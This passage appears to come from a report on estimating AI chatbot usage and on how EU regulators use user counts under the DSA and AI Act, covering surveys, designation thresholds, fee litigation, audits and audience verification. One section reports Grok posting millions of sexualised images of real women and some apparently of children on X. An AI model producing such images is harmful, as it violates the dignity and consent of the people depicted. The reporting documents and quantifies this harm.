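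OpenAI's latest declared figure, 185.6 million, is 17% above its previous one. Microsoft's rate for France rose from 47.8% to 49.6% in one quarter, according to *La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l’IA* (Rakt, 2026).

### What a survey can check

Eurostat's figure is the only one of the four that comes from a survey. National statistical institutes questioned about 330,000 people in 2025, in person, by telephone or online, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026). For a simple random sample that large, the margin of error from chance is under 0.2 percentage points. If the sample were split equally among the 27 countries, each would have about 12,000 people, and Italy's 20% would have a margin of 0.7 points. Real survey designs have somewhat larger margins, but chance clearly doesn't explain why Eurostat's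 and Microsoft's figures for Denmark differ.

Wrong answers are a bigger concern. The institutes asked about using tools to create content such as text, images, code or videos, so someone who only asks a chatbot about train times might reasonably say no. A student may not want to tell an interviewer that a chatbot wrote their essay. Others may say yes because they once saw a colleague use one.

The two kinds of error combine as they do in software that sorts messages into categories. If a tenth of users say no and 3% of non-users say yes, the errors nearly cancel, and a reported share of 32.7% corresponds to a true share of about 34%. If a quarter of users say no and no non-users say yes, the true share is about 44%, or 144 million people instead of the 108 million implied by the reported share. Eurostat doesn't publish either error rate with its results.

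In the survey, 9% of non-users said their main reason for not using AI tools was that they didn't know about them. That is about 6% of the age group, or 20 million people, some of whom may have used an assistant inside another product without realising it.

Survey results also lag behind current use. Most countries ask in the second quarter about use in the previous three months. Eurostat published its article on the 2025 survey in April 2026 and plans to update it in April 2027, by which time the 33% will describe a period two years earlier. Questions on generative AI were first included in 2025, so there is no earlier result to show a trend.

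A slow survey is still useful for testing faster sources at the date it covers. In early 2025, OpenAI's declared figure of 41.3 million was only 38% of Eurostat's 108 million. Treating the declared figure as the number of chatbot users in the EU would have given a large underestimate, even though it counts people with several accounts more than once.

The next survey can also test the estimate of 135 million monthly users. If Eurostat asked the same question in spring 2026, the answers will cover almost exactly the quarter in the table. Once the adjustments for age and period of use are reversed, the estimate implies that a little over 40% of people aged 16 to 74 will have said yes. A result near 55% would mean that the true number is close to the top of the range, and one near 30% that it is close to the bottom.

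### Two counts of Grok's images

Outsiders can sometimes sample an AI system's output. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers requests publicly through an account on the social network X. In late December 2025 users began asking it to alter photos of real women and children to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis. On 22 January 2026 the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, each published an estimate of how many sexualised images Grok had posted.

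The newspaper's count is in Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. The reporters got the total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The reporters then ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, one to find images of women and one to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women:

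41% × 4.4 million ≈ 1.8 million

CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed a man, woman or child in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images, or 65%, met this definition. CCDH scaled that up to a total of about 4.6 million images to get an estimate of 3,002,712. It found 101 images that appeared to show children and scaled those up to 23,338.

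Those results have far more digits than the sample supports. Chance alone gives the first a margin of about 30,000 either way. The second is based on only 101 images, so its margin is about 20%, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. "About 3 million" and "about 23,000" are better.

Sample size hardly matters to the difference between 41% and 65%, since 20,000 random images give a margin of error under one percentage point. The definitions matter much more. A third analysis, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found that 53% of 20,000 images showed people in minimal attire, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Together, these figures imply that about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal attire, close to the newspaper's 41%. The match is encouraging but not conclusive, because the two definitions differ and,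 according to Bouchaud in *Grok Unleashed*, AI Forensics collected its images between 25 December and 1 January.

If 81% of CCDH's sexualised images also showed women, its share for women alone would be about 53%. Counting men and boys would then explain about half the gap between CCDH's estimate and the newspaper's. The rest probably comes from CCDH's broad definition and the reporters' deliberately cautious one. TechSpot reported an even higher share of 85% from a researcher named Oh.

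The two main counts aren't fully independent. Both needed a total number of posts from X, and if CCDH's total also came from Tweet Binder, an error in that figure would affect both counts. Both also used AI to sort images. The Decoder's table describes CCDH's analysis as AI-assisted, while a CCDH spokesperson called the sample "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. Both descriptions can be true if people checked the AI's sorting, but a regulator should ask how many images they checked.

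CCDH was also in a legal dispute with Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech at X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending when the counts came out. The newspaper's lower figure, which came from different images and a narrower definition, is a good reason to believe the true number was in the millions. Neither count shows how many different people the images depicted or how many of them had consented, and neither includes images users made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

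The official response began before the counts were published. Conger and colleagues report that governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had already opened investigations, and X had restricted the feature twice by then. When CCDH's figure appeared, the UK government was pressing X to comply with the law (Gilmour, 2026, *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*). The newspaper's article is among the US House Judiciary Committee's documents for 4 February. No regulator appears to have based a decision on either number. Investigators don't need a total count to decide whether a particular image is illegal, though the scale can affect how urgently they act.

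### Writing down the result

To use an estimate, a reader needs a central figure, a range, what the estimate counts, the date it describes and the strongest reason it may be wrong. Here are the two cases in that form, with the Grok estimate limited to women so that the sources can be compared.

| Item | EU chatbot use | Grok's images |
|---|---|---|
| Central figure | 135 million | 2 million |
| Range | 100 to 175 million | 1.8 to 2.4 million |
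| What it counts | People aged 13 or over who used a standalone chatbot in an average month | Sexualised images of women that Grok posted publicly on X |
| Date | January to March 2026 | About 31 December 2025 to 8 January 2026 |
| Strongest reason it may be wrong | The only survey describes early 2025, and sources disagree on whether use then grew by 20% or 56% | Software did most of the sorting, and a definition that left out swimwear would give a lower number |

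The top of the Grok range is CCDH's 3 million multiplied by the 81% from AI Forensics. The range is narrower than the EU one mainly because the images were public, so outsiders could look at them. It doesn't allow for an error in the total number of posts.

The last row should name one specific weakness, so that the next person has something to check. "All estimates are uncertain" applies to every figure, so it doesn't help them. It also helps to put the unit and range in the same sentence as the number: "Between 100 million and 175 million people in the EU, probably about 135 million, used a standalone AI chatbot in an average month in early 2026." Anyone quoting that sentence would have to edit it to leave out the unit and range.

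## Using an estimate in a decision that binds a company

An estimate of 100 million to 175 million chatbot users is good enough for a ministry planning a digital skills programme. It is much less useful to an official deciding whether a company falls under a law, because the answer can only be yes or no and the company can challenge it in court. The EU has been making such decisions under the DSA since 2023, and the disputes over them show which errors in a user figure can change the result.

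### Who counts towards the 45 million

The Commission can designate a service as "very large" when it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Designation subjects the service to more regulation and gives the Commission power to enforce the rules against it (Peers, 2026).

Article 33 of the DSA allows the Commission to take the user number from the figure that the provider must publish every six months, from extra information that the Commission or a national regulator requests from the provider, or from "any other information available", which is broad enough to cover third-party estimates. If the Commission relies on anything beyond the published figure, it must give the provider ten working days to comment on its preliminary findings.

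The Commission ends a designation only after the service has stayed below the threshold for an uninterrupted year, according to the text of Article 33 in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*. The Commission designated the adult site Stripchat in December 2023 and ended the designation in May 2025, but the extra duties ran for another four months. A company designated because of a counting error can therefore expect to face the consequences for more than a year.

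The Commission's guidance on how to count users is not binding. It encouraged providers to describe their methods but did not require most of them to, according to Allen & Overy's *The European Commission publishes guidance on DSA*. Much of what is now clear on how to count comes from a court case involving Zalando.

Zalando sells its own stock alongside goods from other traders, and only the other traders' listings count as third-party content under the DSA. The Commission counted everyone who used the site, more than 83 million people a month. Zalando claimed about 30 million, based on the value of the other traders' sales. The EU's General Court sided with the Commission in September 2025 (Euronews, 2025). Zalando couldn't tell which users had seen other traders' listings, so the Commission could treat all of them as having seen some.

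Zalando's method was weak because it used a share of sales to estimate a share of people. Someone who buys one of Zalando's own coats may have scrolled past fifty from other sellers. To fall below the threshold of 45 million users, Zalando needed evidence that fewer than 54% of its 83 million users had seen a partner's listing.

Garot explains in *On the importance of "average monthly active recipients" (AMAR)* that the same judgment clarified who is an active recipient. A person counts when the platform has shown them content it hosts, even if they haven't registered, bought anything or accepted cookies. Providers may leave out accidental visits, and should remove bots and duplicates where possible. The minimum stay that counts can range from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. A site with 50 million monthly visitors who stay for at least 3 seconds, but only 44 million who stay for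 at least 45, could be above or below the threshold depending on which minimum applies.

The judges accepted that such a broad definition may lead some providers to overcount. They saw no problem with that, because designation depends on a threshold and not on an exact number, whereas undercounting would defeat the purpose of the law. Their reasoning is right for a service far above the threshold but less convincing for Roblox, which could have the extra duties only because of a 4% overcount.

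### ChatGPT and the margin to the threshold

The 159.1 million recipients that OpenAI declared for ChatGPT's search function cover the six months to 31 March 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission*. The Commission designated the service on 31 August. The declared figure would have to be overstated about 3.5 times to change the result:

159.1 million ÷ 45 million ≈ 3.5

More than 70% of the recipients in OpenAI's count would have to be duplicates. OpenAI has counted accounts and cookies, so some are probably duplicates, but an overcount that large is very hard to believe.

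The number is also more credible because OpenAI supplied it, and OpenAI had nothing to gain from falsely telling a regulator that it was over the threshold. A company-reported figure deserves much more suspicion when it exempts the company from a law.

The question of whether a chatbot is a search engine held up the decision, and a more accurate user count would not have helped to answer it. The European Commission confirmed in October 2025 that it was assessing ChatGPT, as Verfassungsblog noted, and took another ten months to settle the question. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web in response to users' queries.

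The same division shows how much error is tolerable in other cases. The European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* gives the figures for the four services designated in 2026.

| Service | Declared monthly users in the EU | Error that would put it on the other side of the line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT search | 159.1 million | Overstated 3.5 times | Designated, August 2026 |
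| Reddit | 57.2 million | Overstated by 27% | Designated, August 2026 |
| WhatsApp | 51.7 million | Overstated by 15% | Designated, January 2026 |
| Roblox | 46.6 million | Overstated by 4% | Designated, August 2026 |
| Telegram | 41 million | True figure 10% higher | Not designated |
| Pornhub | 32 million | True figure 41% higher | Designated, December 2023 |

If the figure comes from an outside firm, the margin has to be wider. In the academic test of Similarweb against websites' own counts, the error for a single site had a standard deviation of about 0.184 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, after correcting for the typical undercount. If errors follow a bell curve on that scale:

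chance that the true figure is above 45 million = Φ(log₁₀(corrected estimate ÷ 45 million) ÷ 0.184)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. A corrected estimate of 60 million gives a 75% chance that the service is above the threshold. The estimate must be 77 million for a 90% chance and 90 million, twice the threshold, for a 95% chance. A careful official would want an even wider margin for a chatbot, which may not resemble the sites in the test.

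### Telegram

Telegram is a messaging app that also has public groups and channels. Private messages don't count under the DSA, so the company has to work out how many of its users visit the public parts. In February 2024 it declared 41 million such users, just under the threshold.

The Belgian telecoms regulator, BIPT, supervises Telegram under the DSA because the company's legal representative is in Belgium. BIPT told Euronews (*Telegram still doesn't meet large platform requirements under DSA*, 2024) that different ways of counting active users could give different numbers, but that it had received none above 45 million. In August 2024, Telegram replaced its figure with a statement that it had "significantly fewer than 45 million" users. A Commission official told Bloomberg (2024) that leaving out the exact number was a breach of the DSA.

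The Commission's research department, the Joint Research Centre, then began its own calculation of Telegram's user count, according to PhoneArena's *Telegram under scrutiny from EU officials about potentially lying about user count*. The official who spoke to Bloomberg named Similarweb and Semrush as outside sources. Similarweb's data showed that Telegram averaged 50.7 million monthly Android users in only seven of the EU's 27 countries between February and July 2024.

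Similarweb's figure doesn't contradict Telegram's, even though adding the other 20 countries and everyone with an iPhone could only raise it, because Similarweb can't tell whether someone opened a public channel or only sent a message to a relative. Suppose the true total for the whole EU was 75 million. Telegram would reach the 45 million threshold if 60% of those people used its public parts, and its own figure of 41 million would be right if about 55% did. The case would then depend on five percentage points in a share that no outside firm can measure. Buying a second app panel wouldn't help, because it couldn't measure that share either.

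The Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was for Telegram to separate the two groups, "but we could take all users into account if necessary". A year later, the Zalando judgment gave some support to counting all users. But the two cases may differ, because Zalando could not say who had seen its partners' listings, whereas Telegram may well be able to tell from its records who has opened a channel.

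The Commission hasn't used this option. In February 2025, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that Telegram was not designated and remained under Belgian supervision (*Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*, 2025). In June 2025, Euronews (2025) was still reporting Telegram's claim of 41 million users, a figure then 16 months old. BIPT's *Annual Activity Report on the application of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* mentions, without naming any company, that questions went out during 2025 about how to calculate and publish user numbers. It also notes that no very large platform was based in Belgium that year. Telegram was still not on the Commission's list on 6 November 2026, more than two years after officials began gathering evidence. There appears to be no public finding on whether the 41 million figure was right.

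WhatsApp, which also combines private messaging with a public feature called Channels, shows that the separation is possible. The Commission designated it in January 2026 because Channels alone had reached the threshold, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026). WhatsApp's provider had reported 51.7 million users, so the Commission didn't have to estimate the number.

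In early 2025, OpenAI's declared figure for ChatGPT search was almost the same as Telegram's, and OpenAI's next figure was far over the threshold. A fast-growing service just under the threshold will often settle the matter within a year by declaring a figure above it. Where growth is slow, as it may be at Telegram, the regulator has to ask for records.

### Overriding Pornhub's figure

The Commission has been willing to reject a declared number, as it did when it designated Pornhub in December 2023 even though the site's owner, Aylo, was publishing a much lower figure. According to Brussels Signal's *Pornhub puts up stiff opposition to EC over size measurement* (2024), Aylo gave 32 million for the six months to 31 January 2024 and said it had sent the Commission extensive data and an explanation of its method. Aylo asked the General Court to annul the designation, and Garot lists the case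 as pending.

Only Pornhub was designated, even though its declared figure was further below the line than Telegram's. The most likely explanation is that an outside estimate of visitors is close to the number of active recipients for Pornhub, because nearly everyone who visits a video site sees the videos it hosts, but not for Telegram.

This is only a guess, because the Commission hasn't published its decision on Pornhub. On its list, nine of the ten designations since December 2023 carry the note "decision not yet available". The exception is the online shop Shein. The missing decision matters little for ChatGPT, because its provider declared that it was over the threshold. For Pornhub, nobody outside the case can check what evidence the Commission had, how it corrected any estimate or what margin of error it allowed.

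### Sharing out the cost of supervision

The Commission based its 2023 supervision fees on data from Sensor Tower and Similarweb instead of the providers' own numbers. It applied the same method to all the services and attached it to each company's fee decision, and TikTok and Meta both sued.

According to the General Court's judgment (2025), TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the numbers that providers already publish, and asked for more information if any looked incomplete, instead of creating a parallel count that gave a different result from the one used for designation. TikTok also argued that the method departed from the legal definition of an active recipient and discriminated between platforms. According to a Particle.news summary, *Meta and TikTok Challenge EU Supervisory Fee Under Digital Services Act*, TikTok also complained that the method counted people with several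 devices more than once.

The Commission replied that the providers' numbers weren't comparable. Companies had used different methods and data, with different degrees of precision, and some had claimed confidentiality. The Commission also had little time. Under the fee rules, it works with the information available on 31 August. It told TikTok its provisional fee on 29 September 2023, received TikTok's comments on 12 October and adopted the final decision on 27 November.

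The Commission's strongest point was that a fee depends on relative size. Suppose three services with 100, 100 and 200 million users share a cost of EUR 40 million.

| | Service A | Service B | Service C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True users | 100 million | 100 million | 200 million |
| Correct fee | EUR 10.0 million | EUR 10.0 million | EUR 20.0 million |
| Fee if every count is 30% too low | EUR 10.0 million | EUR 10.0 million | EUR 20.0 million |
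| Fee if only A's count is 50% too high | EUR 13.3 million | EUR 8.9 million | EUR 17.8 million |

If every platform's user count is off by the same 30%, the fees don't change, but the same error could determine whether a platform falls above or below the 45 million line. TikTok's complaints were partly about the situation in the last row. Double counting would raise its fee and lower everyone else's if its users were more likely than other platforms' users to have two devices, but would not affect the fees if they were equally likely.

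The providers' own figures have the same weakness, and it is worse because each company chooses its own method. A company that removes duplicates carefully would pay more than its share if its rivals removed them more aggressively. A single outside method at least applies the same rules to every company, though its panel may represent some services' users better than others'.

### What the General Court decided

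On 10 September 2025 the General Court accepted the Commission's case for a common method. The judges reasoned that the fee depends on each service's number relative to the others, and that the Commission could reasonably doubt whether the providers' methods were consistent. The fee rules list declared figures, requested information and other available information as alternatives, with no order of priority, so the Commission was free to use outside data.

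The Commission lost because of the form of its decision. The DSA requires it to set out the detailed fee method in a delegated act, a type of secondary law. Before adopting one, the Commission must consult experts from every member state, and the European Parliament or the Council can object before it takes effect. The court treated the user count as an essential part of the fee method. The Commission had avoided that scrutiny by putting the user count in an annex to individual decisions.

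The Commission argued that a detailed method in a delegated act would need updating every year as estimation improved. The judges answered that the DSA provides for delegated acts so that the count can change with markets and technology. The Commission also argued that it had to protect data firms' business secrets. The judges replied that the annex contained no such secrets, so moving the method into a delegated act would not have exposed any.

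Because the court annulled the decision on this ground, it didn't rule on whether the method fitted the legal definition, treated platforms equally or respected TikTok's right to be heard. Tar and Newman (2025) concluded in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* that the rulings left open whether relying on third-party data is fair or proportionate. The judgment is therefore authority for using outside estimates in principle, but the court didn't approve Sensor Tower's or Similarweb's accuracy.

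The judges held that the number of active recipients must mean the same thing throughout the DSA, whether for designation or for fees. Garot takes this to mean that the Commission must adopt a single method for every purpose. This reasoning could cause problems later, because a method can be good at comparing services but bad at determining whether one of them has more or fewer than 45 million recipients. If the Commission wrote its 2023 method into a delegated act and also used it for designation, an undercount that cancels out in the fees would keep large services from being designated.

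### The appeals and the missing method

TikTok and Meta didn't get their money back. The court kept the fee decisions in force until the Commission replaces them, for no more than 12 months after the judgment becomes final. The 12 months run from that day in both the judgment and the court's press release, Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), and an appeal postpones it. Garot instead counts from the date of the judgment, which would have put the deadline in September 2026.

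The Commission appealed the Meta judgment (C-744/25 P) on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*. The Commission also appealed the TikTok judgment (C-745/25 P). Zalando has appealed the judgment in its own case, so the highest EU court may have to deal with both the definition of an active recipient and the method for counting them.

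In February, Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* that the Commission had made work on a new method a lower priority. In August, Brandstätter still described the court challenges as pending and the method as unclear. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no ruling on the two appeals and no new delegated act.

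The number of disputes keeps growing. In March 2026 the European Commission listed eleven open cases over its fees, two about the 2023 decisions, three about 2024 and six about 2025. Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat are among the latest to sue. If the Commission loses its appeals, it will have to adopt a method before it can set TikTok's 2023 fee again, and the later fees may be affected too. If it wins, TikTok will probably raise its unexamined objections to the data again.

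The fee system does correct one kind of estimate, the Commission's forecast of its own costs. In 2025 the Commission spent EUR 15.7 million less on supervision than it had forecast, and it will take that surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027. Its report describes no similar correction for user numbers, although one would be easy to design. If verified counts later showed that a service had paid for too many users, the Commission could reduce that service's next fee.

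### Thresholds in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk", to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The main threshold for this group is based on the computation used to train a model, not on how many people use it. As adopted, the act presumes that a model belongs in the group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

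An outsider can estimate that number from the chips:

training computation = chips × peak calculations per second × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a developer trained a model on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days at 35% of peak speed. Each chip can do about 990 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so the total is about 1.8 × 10²⁵, nearly twice the threshold of 10²⁵. But if the number of chips and the length of the run could each be off by a factor of 1.5, and the percentage of peak speed by a factor of 1.4, the errors combine to a factor of about 1.9. The total could then be anywhere from 0.9 to 3.5 × 10²⁵, a range that starts below the threshold. The estimate would justify asking the developer for its training records, but not a finding that the model is covered. A rough estimate is enough for the largest recent models, which probably exceed the threshold by a factor of ten or more.

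The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the computing threshold, based on criteria in an annex to the act. One criterion is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the act presumes if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Another is the number of registered end users, for which the act sets no threshold.

Phone and web panels are almost useless for counting business users, because they miss API use. The developer's records may not show the number either. A software company that builds a model into its product is one registered customer, though 5,000 firms may use the product. A developer of an open-weight model may have no registrations. Before anyone estimates the number, the Commission needs to say which of these businesses count as users.

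A similar threshold has already decided a case under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. One of the law's tests is whether a service has at least 10,000 business users a year. The Commission brought Facebook Marketplace under the law in September 2023, then removed it in April 2025 after finding that it had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. The General Court annulled the original designation in June 2026, more than a year after it had ended, according to SCL's *General Court annuls decision designating Meta as a gatekeeper for Marketplace* (2026).

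### Matching the evidence to the decision

How sure an official has to be depends on what happens if the figure is wrong. For a preliminary step, a simple rule is to act if:

chance of being over the line × harm from missing it > chance of being under × harm from acting wrongly

If an official thinks that overlooking a very large service is 20 times as bad as sending an unnecessary letter to a small one, the letter is worth sending whenever the chance that the service is very large exceeds about 5%. An uncorrected panel estimate is often good enough to judge that. A 5% chance doesn't justify designation, because the law requires the service to have 45 million users and a court will want to see evidence that it does.

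An outside estimate near a threshold is best used to start an inquiry. The official sends it to the company with the method attached and asks for the company's own count, which may show that the estimate was wrong. If the company can't or won't separate the users who count toward the threshold from those who don't, the Zalando judgment suggests that the regulator may count them all. The official should still state in the decision that the figure is an upper limit.

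To contest an estimate, a company needs to know the definition used, the dates, countries and devices covered, any correction the regulator applied and the range of error. The data firm can disclose these without giving up its trade secrets. The company also needs its own estimated number early enough to compare it with its records. TikTok's comments came 13 days after the provisional fee, which is little time to examine a method that covers every large platform in Europe.

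Publishing the method also lets other people check the estimate. A rival whose share of the costs depends on TikTok's number has a reason to do so, and researchers can test whether the method favours some kinds of service. A right to sue afterwards is a weaker safeguard because a ruling can take years. Zalando waited more than two years for a first judgment on its designation and has now appealed.

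| Decision | What a mistake costs the company | When a third-party estimate is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the company's count | Some staff time | When there is a realistic chance that the service is over the line |
| Dividing a fee among services | Money, which the regulator can credit later | When one published method covers every service, its errors are similar across them and each company can challenge its number |
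| Designating a service or model | Extra duties that may last for years | When the estimate counts the right people or calculations and its margin to the threshold is larger than its known error |
| Setting a fine per user | Money in direct proportion to the error | Almost never, unless the company withholds its records |

The lower and upper bounds on DeepSeek's number of users in South Korea differed by a factor of eight, which shows the problem with the last row. For a decision like that, the regulator needs the company's records and someone independent to check them.

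## Getting reported figures that someone has checked

The DSA seems to provide both reported figures and checks on them, through its six-monthly user numbers and its yearly independent audits of very large services. The audits cover the user count, but they mostly test whether the company followed its own method, which is less than a regulator needs when a service is close to a threshold.

### How auditors test a user count under the DSA

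Companies publish very different amounts of detail. The photo site Pexels states only that its EU average for July to December 2025 was below 45 million. SAP's *Monthly Active Recipients According to the DSA* gives an exact number, 221,338. Google's *Information about Monthly Active Recipients under the Digital Services Act (EU)* (2025) gives counts by member state for services such as Google Maps and Google Play.

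Once the Commission has designated a service, an auditor has to give a verdict of positive, positive with comments, or negative on each of its obligations. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services. On the duty to publish user numbers, 91% of the verdicts were positive (21 services), 9% were positive with comments (two services), and none were negative. On the duty to tell people promptly what happened to the content they reported, 43% of the verdicts were negative.

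The audit report on Google Play that Google (2025) published shows what a fairly careful test of a user count involves. To reach its positive verdict, the auditor recalculated the six-month average, read the records of Google's internal checks on the script that extracts the numbers, looked at which employees could change that script, and confirmed that suitable managers had signed off before publication.

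None of the listed steps involved recounting users from raw logs or estimating how many signed-out visitors were the same person. Google also chose the definition of a user, which was someone in the EU, signed in or not, who engaged with the service at least once per "28 days/month". The same auditor gave Google Play a negative verdict on another duty because Google was late in handling one of only four notices from organisations whose reports get priority. Google had set the benchmark for that deadline too. Auditors can therefore be strict about whether a company met its benchmark without testing whether the benchmark is a good one.

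The auditor accepted errors of up to 5%, which is fine for a service with far more than 45 million users. But Roblox's count is less than 5% above that threshold, so an auditor using the same tolerance could approve it even if the true number were below 45 million.

The test for the social network X was lighter. According to BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), the auditor questioned staff, looked at the published page and inspected a written procedure. BDO lists no recalculation, yet its verdict was also positive. It says only X, the Commission and the national regulator should use the report. BDO also found that X had promptly given the Commission more information about its calculation, so officials do sometimes ask how a published number was calculated. Google Play received no such request during its audit year.

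These differences are possible because the EU's rules for the audits don't prescribe how to test a number or define a material error. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, says that companies can set their own benchmarks and that large audit firms objected to the lack of common criteria. Companies also choose and pay their auditors. X replaced its first auditor, FTI Consulting, after a relatively critical report, while every other company kept its auditor, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025). An auditor who can lose a client over a critical report has a reason to be lenient, though this doesn't prove why X switched.

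The more serious gap for anyone relying on the 45 million threshold is that only designated services need an audit. Auditors can catch a designated company that reports too many users, but not one that avoids designation by reporting too few. Telegram's figure of 41 million is below the threshold, so it doesn't need an audit.

Nobody has yet audited OpenAI's count of 185.6 million under the DSA. ChatGPT's extra duties start in January 2027, and the first group of services published their audit reports more than a year after their duties began, so the first audit of ChatGPT's number will probably appear in 2028.

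### Stock-market rules

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States can face lawsuits and SEC charges if it misleads investors about its users. Under SEC guidance from 2020, a company that publishes a performance measure, such as its number of users, should define it, explain how it is calculated, and say why it is useful to investors and how managers use it. If the method changes, the company should consider disclosing the reason and the effect, and recalculating earlier figures. The guidance doesn't require companies to publish user numbers, and it doesn't prescribe how to count users.

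Financial auditors give an opinion on a company's accounts. They also read the rest of the annual report for conflicts with the accounts, but they don't have to verify it. A company that claims 50 million subscribers at $20 a month should have about $12 billion in yearly subscription revenue, and an auditor would probably notice if the accounts showed half that. But the auditor would have no reason to notice if the company claimed 50 million free users and really had 40 million.

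Even a listed company can report wrong figures for years. In April 2022, when it was still listed, Twitter disclosed that it had overstated its daily users for three years, by up to 1.9 million. When someone with several linked accounts used one of them, Twitter had counted them all as active. The error was less than 1% of the total, but the same kind of double counting matters in the dispute over ChatGPT's user count.

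AI companies' 2026 listings have produced few usable numbers. SpaceX gave a figure for Grok without explaining how it counts use inside X. The Chinese developer MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January, reported more than 200 million users in total but only about 28 million in an average month. OpenAI's filing is confidential, so outsiders can't yet see which measures it will give investors.

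Companies can also stop publishing a measure. Meta stopped reporting Facebook's daily and monthly users in 2024, and Netflix stopped reporting quarterly subscriber numbers in 2025. Analysts who rely on filings may therefore lose a data series just as it becomes interesting.

Verification can fail even when a buyer insists on it, because the company being checked may supply the data. In 2021 JPMorgan Chase paid $175 million for Frank, a student-finance start-up that claimed more than 4 million users but had fewer than 300,000. When the bank asked for proof, Frank's founder, Charlie Javice, paid a data scientist to invent a customer list. An outside firm then correctly counted the rows in that list. A jury convicted Javice of fraud in 2025.

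### How advertising industries agree on a count

Advertisers have wanted verified audience figures for more than a century because they pay by audience size. In 1914 American publishers and advertisers set up the Audit Bureau of Circulations, whose auditors checked newspapers' claimed sales against the newspapers' records. Britain got its own bureau in 1931. Membership fees paid for the work.

Such audits can miss fraud if the records are false. In 2004 the New York newspaper Newsday admitted to overstating its daily sales by nearly 100,000 copies. Its staff had faked records to hide this. The paper's owner set aside about $90 million to compensate advertisers. The fear of paying such refunds probably deters fraud better than the audit does.

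In American broadcasting and online advertising, the Media Rating Council accredits the firms that measure audiences. Its members include broadcasters, online platforms, advertisers and agencies. Working groups of members agree on a standard and publish a draft for comment. A measurement firm that wants accreditation discloses its method to the council and pays for an audit by an accounting firm. A committee of members then reads the audit report, which stays confidential, and decides whether to accredit the firm.

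The council can also withdraw its approval. In 2021 it suspended the accreditation of Nielsen's national television ratings after finding that Nielsen had undercounted viewers during the pandemic, when its staff couldn't visit the homes in its panel. Nielsen regained accreditation in 2023. Advertisers kept using its ratings in the meantime because they had no established replacement, which limited the harm to Nielsen.

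Britain instead uses joint industry bodies, in which the buyers and sellers of advertising commission one measurement together. Barb does this for television and UKOM for online audiences. UKOM sets out its requirements, invites bids and endorses a supplier, currently Ipsos, which combines a recruited panel of about 10,000 people with counts from tags on participating websites and apps. Subscriptions pay for the measurement. Because rivals share one method, none of them can choose a flattering definition, and a publisher that distrusts a competitor's number can question the method in the body they both belong to.

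This model could work for chatbots that carry advertising. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European countries shortly before its designation, according to Slaughter and May (2026). Advertisers therefore have a reason to ask for an independent count, as they did with Netflix, which joined Barb in 2022 as it prepared to sell advertising. But they would pay only for a count of the people who see advertisements. That count would leave out business accounts, API use and most paid plans, so a regulator could use it to check only part of the total.

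### Confidential returns to public agencies

A company may be more willing to give an exact figure to an agency that promises not to publish it. Under EU rules adopted in 2024, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing demand must report their energy and water use, waste heat, renewable energy and computing capacity every year. The Commission publishes totals and keeps each site's figures confidential. At first, only about a third of the data centres required to report did so. The reports don't cover how much of the work is AI or how many requests a site answers.

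The US Energy Information Administration requires utilities to report their electricity sales, but those reports mostly group data centres with offices and shops as commercial customers. The agency tried surveying data centres directly alongside its 2018 survey of commercial buildings, but few responded. Voluntary surveys work badly in an industry with a few secretive companies, because if one large operator refuses to answer, a big part of the total can be missing.

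Electricity use is easier to check than other usage figures because an agency can compare a data centre's return with the utility's meter readings. No outside party keeps such a record of users or tokens. To check token counts, an agency would have to compare them with the company's bills to customers, which exclude free use, or with its computing capacity, which can only rule out figures that are too high.

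Confidentiality also limits what officials can do with the answers. Agencies can use data collected under the main US statistical confidentiality act only for statistics, and an official who discloses a company's answers can go to prison for up to five years. This gives companies less reason to lie, but a statistical agency couldn't tell a regulator that a particular company had crossed a threshold, so the answers wouldn't help the regulator designate companies.

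### Sharing totals without sharing records

Some companies already publish grouped data from users' conversations, such as Anthropic's Economic Index. The usual safeguard is to leave out small groups. A stronger one, called differential privacy, adds random noise so that the published number would look almost the same whether or not any one person was in the data. For a simple count in which each person appears once:

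published count = true count + random noise of typical size 1/ε

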